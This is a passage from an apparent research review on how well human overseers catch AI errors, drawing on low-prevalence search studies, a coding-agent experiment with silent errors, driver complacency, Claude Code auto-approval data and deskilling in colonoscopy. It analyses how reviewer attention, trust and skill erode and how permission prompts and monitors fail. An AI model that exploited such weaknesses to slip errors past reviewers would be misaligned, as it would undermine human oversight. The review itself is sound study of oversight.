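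But missing an error and rejecting a sound output are seldom equally bad. In the last row of the table, misjudging a faulty output matters 50 times as much as misjudging a sound one, and the ideal detection rate returns to about 75%. The overseer then rejects 89 of the 990 sound outputs to catch seven or eight errors. An organisation that wants this much protection has to accept about a dozen false rejections for each error caught. An overseer who gets complaints about delays but hardly ever about missed errors may personally be worse off for rejecting a sound output than for missing an error, and would then have reason to catch even fewer than 10% of errors.

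A laboratory study in which half the outputs are faulty and every correct answer earns the same bonus therefore has the conditions in the first row of the table. Using its 84% detection rate as a measure of readiness can give a result that is wrong by a factor of eight, even if the study's measurements are accurate.

### How real people depart from the ideal

Experiments support the main idea. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons of low target prevalence (1 to 30%) with medium prevalence (40 to 60%) from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say that none was present. The criterion shifted by 1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), while sensitivity hardly changed (a difference of 0.13, with an interval that includes zero). The true shift in criterion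 may be smaller, since small studies tended to report more extreme results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

Yet people seem to shift less than they should under the formula with equal stakes. If someone misses 10% of targets when half the images contain one, an ideal searcher with the same sensitivity would miss about 70% at a prevalence of 1%. A fourfold increase, like the one in the baggage experiment, would raise the miss rate only to 40%. People may be slow to adjust, or they may feel that overlooking a weapon is worse than opening a harmless bag, even in a simulation. Both explanations are consistent with the formula, and researchers can't distinguish them from miss rates alone. Payoffs do matter in practice, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the effect of rarity.

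The ideal overseer also knows the error rate, whereas real people have to estimate it. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the shift was smaller, and in some tasks it disappeared. They also describe a road-hazard experiment in which people missed more hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, the criterion shifted in the opposite direction, so that people counted more borderline cases as belonging to a category as it became rarer.

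This finding complicates the argument that laboratories overstate readiness. People overseeing AI often never learn whether an approval was right, so they might drift towards approval less than participants in a search experiment with constant feedback. But overseers who count undiscovered failures as successes would underestimate how often errors occur.

A rival explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity. Participants reported their own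 lapses, and the researchers did not control who had them, so people who were bad at the task for other reasons may have had more lapses.

The two explanations are hard to reconcile. Someone who answers "no target" without properly looking will appear less sensitive as well as more inclined to say no, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity. The difference matters for AI oversight because each problem needs a different remedy. Telling people that missing an error has very serious consequences may shift their criterion for reporting one, but it may do little for an overseer who has stopped reading.

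Finally, people in AI studies can lean towards approval even when errors are common. In the third Microsoft Research study, where half the answers were wrong, people using the standard trace caught 54% of wrong answers and rejected 8% of right ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5. An ideal overseer with that sensitivity would have caught 77% and rejected 23% if both kinds of mistake mattered equally. This rough estimate from a small study suggests that a high error rate doesn't automatically make people suspicious enough. However, the simple version of the theory assumes one d′ for all errors, and some of the wrong answers may have been almost impossible to recognise while others were easy.

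### A coding agent with silent and visible failures

*Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) comes closest to testing how expecting errors affects people's oversight of AI. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they checked less after a run of good results, and one had become more careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The researchers then designed an experiment to test whether failures make people more careful.

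The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and could all program in Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each had to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right, made a silent error in another, and failed visibly in the third. The code with the silent error passed automatic checks whose contents participants could not see. In the task with the visible failure, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. They handed in a task once the checks had passed and they were satisfied.

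A reviewer could find the silent errors but might easily overlook them. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a scheduling task, it merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended.

Participants had good reason to be suspicious, because four of the six tasks were faulty and the instructions explained that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee correct code. Even so, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In another four cases, they recognised the error but failed to fix it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

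After the first round, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent errors that participants fixed then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly from then on.

The researchers also traced what participants did before they handed in the code. In both rounds, about 91% did at least some checking beyond the automatic checks, so the feedback did not make people check more often. Their checks did get better, with the share of tasks in which participants tested something relevant to the requirements rising from 50% to 63%, and the share in which they produced evidence of the error rising from 42% to 57%. Neither increase is statistically significant once task difficulty is taken into account. Some participants in the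 first round had the evidence on their screens but did not see what it meant. The share of tasks in which participants recognised the error as an error rose from 31% to 54%, a significant increase.

This suggests that expecting errors gets people to check and can also raise the probability, in the formula for readiness, that they recognise an error after checking. This is because people who suspect an error choose more revealing tests and take odd results more seriously.

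The improvement is not purely an effect of expectation, because by the second round participants had also practised with the interface on three tasks and had a chance to learn what sort of errors the agent made. The experiment could not separate the effect of practice from that of feedback because it had no control group that did the first round without receiving any results. The researchers randomised which set of tasks came first, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain the improvement.

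A further comparison shows a larger difference. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. A failure may put people on their guard, and a single success may be enough to make them relax, but this comparison doesn't establish either.

The evidence for this is weak. The 11 tasks came from six people, and the 24 tasks came from 12. Even if each task is treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.2% to 41% for the smaller group and from 29% to 71% for the larger one. The difference is barely significant in a test that accounts for repeated tasks by the same person (*p* = 0.046). The reported counts also don't quite match. The two groups add up to 13 fixed errors, but the paper's overall figure of 40% for silent errors after a visible failure implies 14.

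Task difficulty adds to the uncertainty. Participants fixed the billing error in 9 of 12 cases (75%) but the scheduling error in only 1 of 12 (8%), and the researchers had not anticipated this gap. In a group of 11, one or two extra people with the scheduling task could noticeably lower the share of errors fixed. The result remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the average difficulty of each task. But only two of the six tasks occurred in both groups, so the adjustment relies on little direct comparison between them.

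The 9.1% is also too low to be explained by vigilance that rises briefly after a visible failure and then wears off. In that case, detection should fall back to about 39%, the rate at which participants fixed the silent error when they met it before that round's visible failure. Even these participants were not entirely unprepared, since by the second round everyone had seen a visible failure in the first. Chance and uneven tasks probably explain part of the gap. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

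Skill mattered as well as expectation. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that reviewing more slowly would have caught more errors.

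### Does seeing more AI errors make people more wary?

*Looks Fine to Me* kept the error rate the same throughout, so it can't show how people respond to a more or less reliable AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the rate. They showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the ten diagrams were wrong, depending on the group. Before each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and at the end they saw a summary of how often it had failed.

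Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. Those who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. Whether the errors were in simple or complicated diagrams did not significantly affect the bids.

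People noticed the error rate and relied on the tool less when it was higher, but they responded weakly. A risk-neutral participant who expected the tool to fail as often as in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on the group. The extreme groups would then have differed by 20 cents instead of 6. Participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, and may have doubted they could, whatever they had seen before. Still, the result fits the pattern from visual search, where people adjust to how common targets are, but less than an ideal observer with equal stakes would.

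The experiment shows that the error rate in a study changes what participants think of the AI. If half the outputs are faulty, participants come to trust the AI less than they would if one in ten were faulty, and researchers then measure the behaviour of these more sceptical people. But the experiment did not ask anyone to find an error, and a person who pays less for a tool will not necessarily check its work more closely.

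### How much expectation inflates detection rates

The experiments give a rough idea of the size of the effect, but they don't support a single correction factor. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the detection rate before feedback was a little over half the rate after it. In visual search, someone who goes from missing 10% of targets to missing 40% finds a third fewer. If these ratios carried over, a 60% detection rate among people who expected errors would correspond to roughly 30 to 40% among people who had no particular reason to expect any.

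The loss could well be larger. Even in the first round of *Looks Fine to Me*, two-thirds of the tasks were faulty and participants knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, so 27.8% is not the detection rate of people who trust their agent. Serious errors may also be much rarer at work than in most of these experiments, and in visual search, larger drops in prevalence went with larger shifts in criterion. With equal stakes, the formula gives a detection rate at a 1% error rate that is about an eighth of the rate at 50%. In practice, detection probably doesn't fall that far, at least if people care more about missed errors than about false rejections.

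The effect of expectation could also be smaller. Practice explains some of the improvement in the second round of *Looks Fine to Me*, and overseers who seldom receive feedback may drift less towards approval than participants in search experiments do. When overseers lack the knowledge to recognise an error, expecting errors can only make them reject more work, whether faulty or sound. A warning would then raise the detection rate without making anyone better at telling the two apart. Readers can't tell whether this has happened unless the researchers also report how often participants rejected sound outputs.

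## Does an hour in the laboratory predict months of supervising an AI?

An hour in the laboratory probably doesn't predict months of supervision well, though most of the evidence comes from drivers and doctors. Attention can flag within an hour, but trust in a system can keep growing for weeks, and unpractised skills may fade over months. Overseers check less of the AI's output when their attention drops or their trust grows, and they recognise fewer errors in what they do check when their skills fade. Each of these changes would lower the detection rate, so a short study that misses them makes overseers look more ready than they are. Experience could also raise the detection rate, because overseers may learn where their AI tends to go wrong.

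### Attention within a session

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while also watching for malfunctions that an automated system missed. The system's reliability either stayed constant or switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one. The researchers presented this as the first evidence that automation complacency, meaning reduced checking of a system that has so far worked well, harms performance. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very well whether or not its reliability changed.

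A one-hour study is long enough for complacency to develop if it takes only twenty minutes. If experiments on AI oversight don't find it, the more likely reason is that participants have only one task, rather than that the session is too short.

In Bailey and Scerbo (2007), *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and the researchers tested over three sessions whether they would detect a single automation failure. Monitoring got worse as participants gained experience with the system, and it was also worse when the system was more reliable and when the monitoring was more mentally demanding. The single-failure experiment of 1996 had found a decline within half an hour, but these results suggest that one session doesn't show the full decline.

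For someone answering permission prompts, the number of requests may matter more than the number of minutes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. After *n* requests, the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))*

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a *C* of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first but only 20% of them from the 65th request onwards. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. When the reviewer had to approve every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automated filter passed on only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though the filter itself let some dangerous actions through.

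This result follows from the assumed curve, and Turan notes that a curve still has to be fitted to real reviewers. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which gives the assumption some support.

A laboratory could also exaggerate how fast attention falls. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reports changes in attention within ten-minute simulator drives, and suggests that these might take longer to appear in a real car because a simulator is less realistic and less engaging. The size of the decline also depends on the comparison. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a study on real roads, used a strong control condition and found that automation did not seem to cause as much fatigue as some earlier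 research and online videos of sleeping drivers had suggested. A driver who falls asleep with the automation on might also have fallen asleep while driving manually. Likewise, an overseer who loses concentration during a dull laboratory task may be bored with the task rather than complacent about the AI.

### Trust over weeks of driving

Trust takes longer to develop, and researchers have followed it in drivers who used level 2 automation in everyday traffic. In *Rinse and repeat*, by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), 29 people in the Boston area each drove a Volvo for four weeks in place of their own car. They could use its Pilot Assist system whenever they liked but still had to watch the road, and cameras recorded what they did. The researchers divided the drivers into three groups because the cars received two software updates during the project.

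The table gives the share of driving time people spent on distracting activities such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. It also shows how many hours of driving with Pilot Assist the researchers analysed.

| Group | Period | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | Weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
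| B (10 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | Weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | Weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | Weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. These drivers were at first less distracted with the automation than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. For eating, grooming and similar activities, the difference from manual driving was statistically significant in both periods and both groups. If the researchers had stopped after two weeks, they might have concluded that Pilot Assist made people more attentive. Because the ranking of the two conditions reversed, short exposure can threaten relative validity as well as absolute validity.

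But the table's figures for the last two weeks come from only one hour of driving with Pilot Assist in group A and 36 minutes in group B, so one or two people could account for much of the increase. Over the whole month, drivers in these groups averaged only 16 to 18 minutes each, less automated driving than in many simulator sessions, although the analysis covered only motorway-type roads and left out poor video. If the increase is real, it probably depends on more than hours of use, and perhaps people relax once the car is part of their normal routine.

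Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Its members drove far more with Pilot Assist, used newer software and heard more in training about the system's benefits, while the other groups' training emphasised its limitations. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. Reagan and colleagues also didn't measure whether distracted drivers missed more hazards.

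Experience can also teach people to satisfy a safeguard without paying attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that many drivers using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders. An overseer who has to tick a box before approving an AI's work could similarly learn to tick it automatically.

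In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how drivers responded to a silent failure after repeated use. Their 45 participants each made five 25-minute simulator drives over 9 to 13 days. For 22 of them, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive, when it failed to slow down for a construction barrier while the display still showed the automation as active. Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing the speed limit sign that marked the start of the failure. For eight of these, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds, and two participants hit the barrier.

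Participants rated their trust higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every drive, probably because an eye-tracking system warned them if they looked away for too long. Their individual glances away seemed to get longer over the first four drives and shorter in the fifth. Nkusi and colleagues suspect that some participants expected something unusual in the final session.

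Nobody experienced the silent failure in the first drive, so the experiment can't show whether the drives before the failure made people respond worse to it. A comparison group that experienced it on the first day would have helped answer that question.

### How users of a coding agent change with experience

The most detailed figures on how people supervise AI over time come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch on full auto-approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience, all of whom had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

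Anthropic found that more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

The rise in auto-approval could mean that people supervise the agent less as they come to trust it, but Anthropic interprets it as a change in how they supervise. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's later figures give this interpretation some support, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. People may reasonably focus on the plan rather than on every command.

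But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more errors caught. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news article about the study, reports that even experienced users leave over 90% of turns uninterrupted. The main reasons for interrupting included supplying missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases) and Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. Interruptions may also partly replace refusals, since a user who refuses an action at a permission prompt doesn't need to interrupt it.

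Approving an agent's actions in advance and intervening while it works also protect against different errors. A user who notices halfway through that an agent is rewriting the wrong file can stop it and undo the changes, but stopping it after it has deleted a database may be too late. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its public API were irreversible. Late intervention may therefore often be good enough, though approval in advance matters most for those rare irreversible actions.

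The study doesn't show that individual users changed, because Anthropic reports averages at each level of experience. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it early, in which case average use of auto-approval would rise with experience even if everyone who stayed kept the same habits. Those who reached 750 sessions were also unusually heavy users, since they had to average almost five sessions a day, weekends included, between mid-September and the study's publication in February. Some users may have switched on auto-approval because they had just discovered a setting they had wanted all along.

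Anthropic says that Claude Code was also improving daily and that its number of users doubled between January and mid-February. If the agent made fewer mistakes, checking it less may have been sensible. The records don't include how many faulty actions the agent took or how many of them users caught, so we can't tell from them whether readiness rose or fell.

More recent data on users' settings show how much of the agent's work goes ahead without a permission prompt. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a standing rule that let Claude run certain shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system) without asking. For 5% of users, the rule covered every shell command. Another 43% had allowed Claude to run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. The share of users with a standing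 rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands.

A laboratory study of permission prompts usually shows every participant every prompt. Suppose participants refuse half the dangerous actions, but 40% of real sessions run on full auto-approval. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, prompts would stop at most 30% of them, and standing rules would reduce that further. Interruptions might prevent some of the remaining harm, but a study that tests only responses to prompts can't measure how much.

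The supervision habits in these figures may already be out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action, and people see far fewer requests for approval. A study that followed users through the summer would have had to separate the effects of their growing experience from the effects of the change in the product.

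There is little other evidence on how people oversee AI over weeks or months. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Their trust also depended on how transparent and consistent the system was. This resembles the pattern among drivers, but growing trust is a problem for readiness only if people also check too little. A professional who has learned that an AI forecasts routine deliveries well might spend less time checking those forecasts and examine unusual ones more closely.

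### Skill over months

An overseer who can no longer do the job without AI may also be unable to recognise when the AI is wrong. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

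Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If the same happened to people who oversee AI, a laboratory study done soon after they started using it would overstate how many errors they could recognise a few months later.

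However, the percentage of examinations that found an adenoma is not a detection rate in the sense used for AI oversight, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. The figure could fall if the patients changed, even if the doctors did not. The patients may have changed, because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Doctors may also have had less time or energy for each examination, since the total number in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

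The results with AI raise the same suspicion. In the later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. A loss of unaided skill can't easily explain why they did no better with help, although they may have become less careful in both kinds of examination. The drop in unaided detection was also very uneven, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the large declines at the centres with the highest initial rates could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

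*Augmentation or erosion?* identified this as the only direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians after exposure to AI. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Three did better afterwards and three did worse. The odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest decline.

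Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some of their examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any decline might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether, which would fit a loss of effort better than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment on mammograms in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

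An overseer who has stopped looking carefully might start again as soon as there is a reason to, but one who has lost the skill would need to practise again. Neither trial tested whether doctors noticed the AI's own mistakes, so both give only indirect evidence about oversight.

### Does experience teach overseers where an AI fails?

Novices may do worse in their first session than they later would, because they have to learn the interface while they look for errors and don't yet know the AI's typical mistakes. Someone who has seen an agent invent prices several times can check every price and skim the rest. Better recognition of errors can make up for some loss of attention. Suppose novices check 90% of faulty outputs and recognise the error in 60% of those, so they catch 54%. If experience raised recognition to 75%, they could check only 72% of faulty outputs and still catch 54%. If growing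 trust led them to check fewer than that, they would catch fewer errors than they did as novices.

Driving research offers some support for such learning. In the other half of the experiment by Nkusi and colleagues, every drive for the 23 participants included five situations that the automation could not handle. Each time, the car issued a takeover request four seconds before the system switched off. The researchers had thought participants might learn that the system had limits and watch it more closely, or learn that it always gave a warning and stop watching. They concluded that the requests kept participants from trusting the system too much, sustained monitoring and improved how people intervened during the silent failure.

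The two groups were in separate studies several months apart, though, and those who would encounter the limits already trusted the system less before their first drive. So at least part of the difference in trust can't be due to what they experienced on the road.

Overseers of AI agents could learn either lesson too. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, but Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A user who has seen it ask sensible questions for weeks might come to rely on it to ask whenever it is unsure, which would work well until the agent made a confident mistake.

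Learning also depends on whether people find out about the errors they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed more silent errors after seeing their results, whereas previous experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Frequent help from an AI may not produce lasting improvement either. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found larger growths in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% while using it, and 36.3% after it was removed. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors, the final rate showed no clear gain over the first (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit.

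Knowledge of an AI's weaknesses can also go out of date. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Someone who had learned in August which tasks needed close supervision would have had to relearn much of it by December. A first-session study could underestimate how well people oversee a stable system with regular feedback, because they learn its weaknesses over time. If an agent changes every few months and its errors often go unnoticed, experience would help less, and growing trust would be more likely to outweigh what people learn.

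## Do people check AI more carefully when mistakes cost something?

People do seem to check AI more carefully when mistakes have consequences for them, but the effect is hard to isolate and may be smaller than one would expect. It is also unclear whether a laboratory study without stakes overstates or understates how carefully professionals check. Participants who lose nothing by approving a faulty answer may skim it where a professional would read it closely, so the study would understate it. But participants also know that researchers will look at their decisions, and they usually have no other work waiting, whereas a professional with a full queue loses time with every check. The laboratory therefore removes most of the consequences of missing an error and most of the time pressure that discourages looking for one, and the result depends on which matters more. One group of radiologists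 found more cancers in a research session than in their ordinary work, although no patient depended on the research session, which suggests that time pressure can matter more.

### Paying for correct answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the largest recent test, three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help. Hidden instructions made it give the tempting wrong answer at random about half the time and the correct answer otherwise, always with a short explanation.

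In the first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, nobody earned anything extra for being right. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. When they asked it and got a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time.

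The third experiment recruited 450 people online. One group earned $0.20 for each correct answer along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after every question whether they had been right. The control group received neither bonuses nor feedback. Among participants who consulted the chatbot, those in the control group rejected 20.0% of its wrong answers (95% confidence interval 16.1 to 23.9), and those who received payment and feedback rejected 42.3% (37.4 to 47.2).

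People in the second group also rejected fewer of the chatbot's correct answers than the control group did (7.8% compared with 12.4%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of everything. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones, was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the control group. The control group could hardly tell them apart, and the difference between its rejection rates for right and wrong answers was not statistically significant.

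These rejection rates cover only questions where people chose to consult the chatbot, and payment and feedback may have changed who consulted it and when. A safer comparison includes every question on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, whether or not the participant consulted the chatbot. Accuracy on those questions rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, a clear improvement but well short of doubling.

Participants who received payment and feedback also did better at the puzzles themselves. Each person had to answer one question without the chatbot, and 64.2% of this group got it right, compared with 42.4% of the control group. So part of the improvement came from people solving more puzzles on their own, not necessarily from checking the AI more. Payment and feedback didn't reduce the harm from faulty advice. Compared with having no chatbot, a faulty one lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points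 in the control group and about 19 points in the group with payment and feedback.

### Why the experiment can't separate payment from feedback

Participants in the third experiment received either both payment and feedback or neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and one alone could have produced the whole improvement. The twenty cents gave people a reason to think harder. People who had just copied a wrong answer learned from the feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes and that the questions are harder than they look, which would make them expect errors even if they had nothing to gain. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent errors they fixed then nearly doubled without any new payment.

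Researchers would need four groups to separate the effects of payment and feedback: payment only, feedback only, both, and neither. The difference matters because overseers often get no feedback in their jobs. If feedback caused most of the effect in this experiment, a bonus or a stern reminder about consequences would achieve much less than one would expect from the 42% figure.

### A time limit

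Shaw and Nave's second experiment made checking harder rather than raising the consequences of errors. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per question and the rest had no time limit. On questions where the chatbot was available, accuracy was 51.9% without the limit and 38.9% with it, counting unanswered questions as wrong.

The time limit did not make people noticeably more willing to accept faulty advice. They adopted the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. But people under time pressure were less able to replace a wrong answer with the right one. Across all three experiments combined, they rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle correctly in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than usual. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions where it was faulty fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

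Most reviewers of AI work have much more than thirty seconds. But a study that gives participants unlimited time and only one task leaves out a pressure most overseers face, and probably overstates how often they would correct an error at work.

### Are small payments the problem?

Twenty cents may be too little to make anyone care. Economists have tested this objection by offering very large sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, including two questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The students first worked on one type of problem for a flat fee, then on another type where a correct answer could earn them $1.30 or $130, depending on their session. The larger bonus was more than a month's income for the typical participant. Adjusted for local prices, the two bonuses were worth about $23.50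 and $2,350 in the United States.

Students took about as long over each problem with the small bonus as with no bonus. With the large one they took about 40% longer, so it did make them try harder, but in five of the six tasks their error rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the small bonus. Even with the large bonus, they got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. A group of 68 researchers and students of experimental economics had expected the bonuses to help more, predicting an average improvement of 25% from no bonus to the small one and another 25% from the small to the large.

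The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, on which scores rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. Enke and colleagues suggest that money makes people rely less on their first intuition, which helps when they can work out the right answer but not when they lack a method for finding it.

This casts doubt on payment as the main cause of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. Both studies used the same kind of puzzle, and a hundredfold increase in pay had only a modest effect in Nairobi, so a bonus of 20 cents seems unlikely to have raised unaided accuracy from 42% to 64%. Feedback is the more plausible explanation. But online workers who want to finish quickly may respond more to a small bonus than students who have set aside an hour. The Nairobi comparison between no bonus and a small one is also weaker than the study's other comparisons, because the unpaid problems always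 came first.

Very high pay can make people perform worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2005), 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games that tested memory, creativity or motor skill. The most a person could earn in each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group, and 400 rupees was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month. Players reached the top performance level in 25.6% of games with the lowest pay, 22.2% with medium pay and 6.3% with the highest. The researchers attribute this to choking under pressure and cite earlier work in which an audience had the same effect on well-practised skills. So participants who feel watched won't always do better.

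These experiments suggest that higher stakes would help most with errors that anyone would recognise after a proper look, such as a refund with the wrong sign, although none of the experiments involved overseeing an AI. If overseers don't know enough to recognise an error, higher stakes may only make them slower and more anxious.

### Why it costs more to motivate overseers of a better AI

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have modelled the problem of paying people to oversee an AI that seldom fails. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, because they have to put effort into checking outputs that are almost always correct. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

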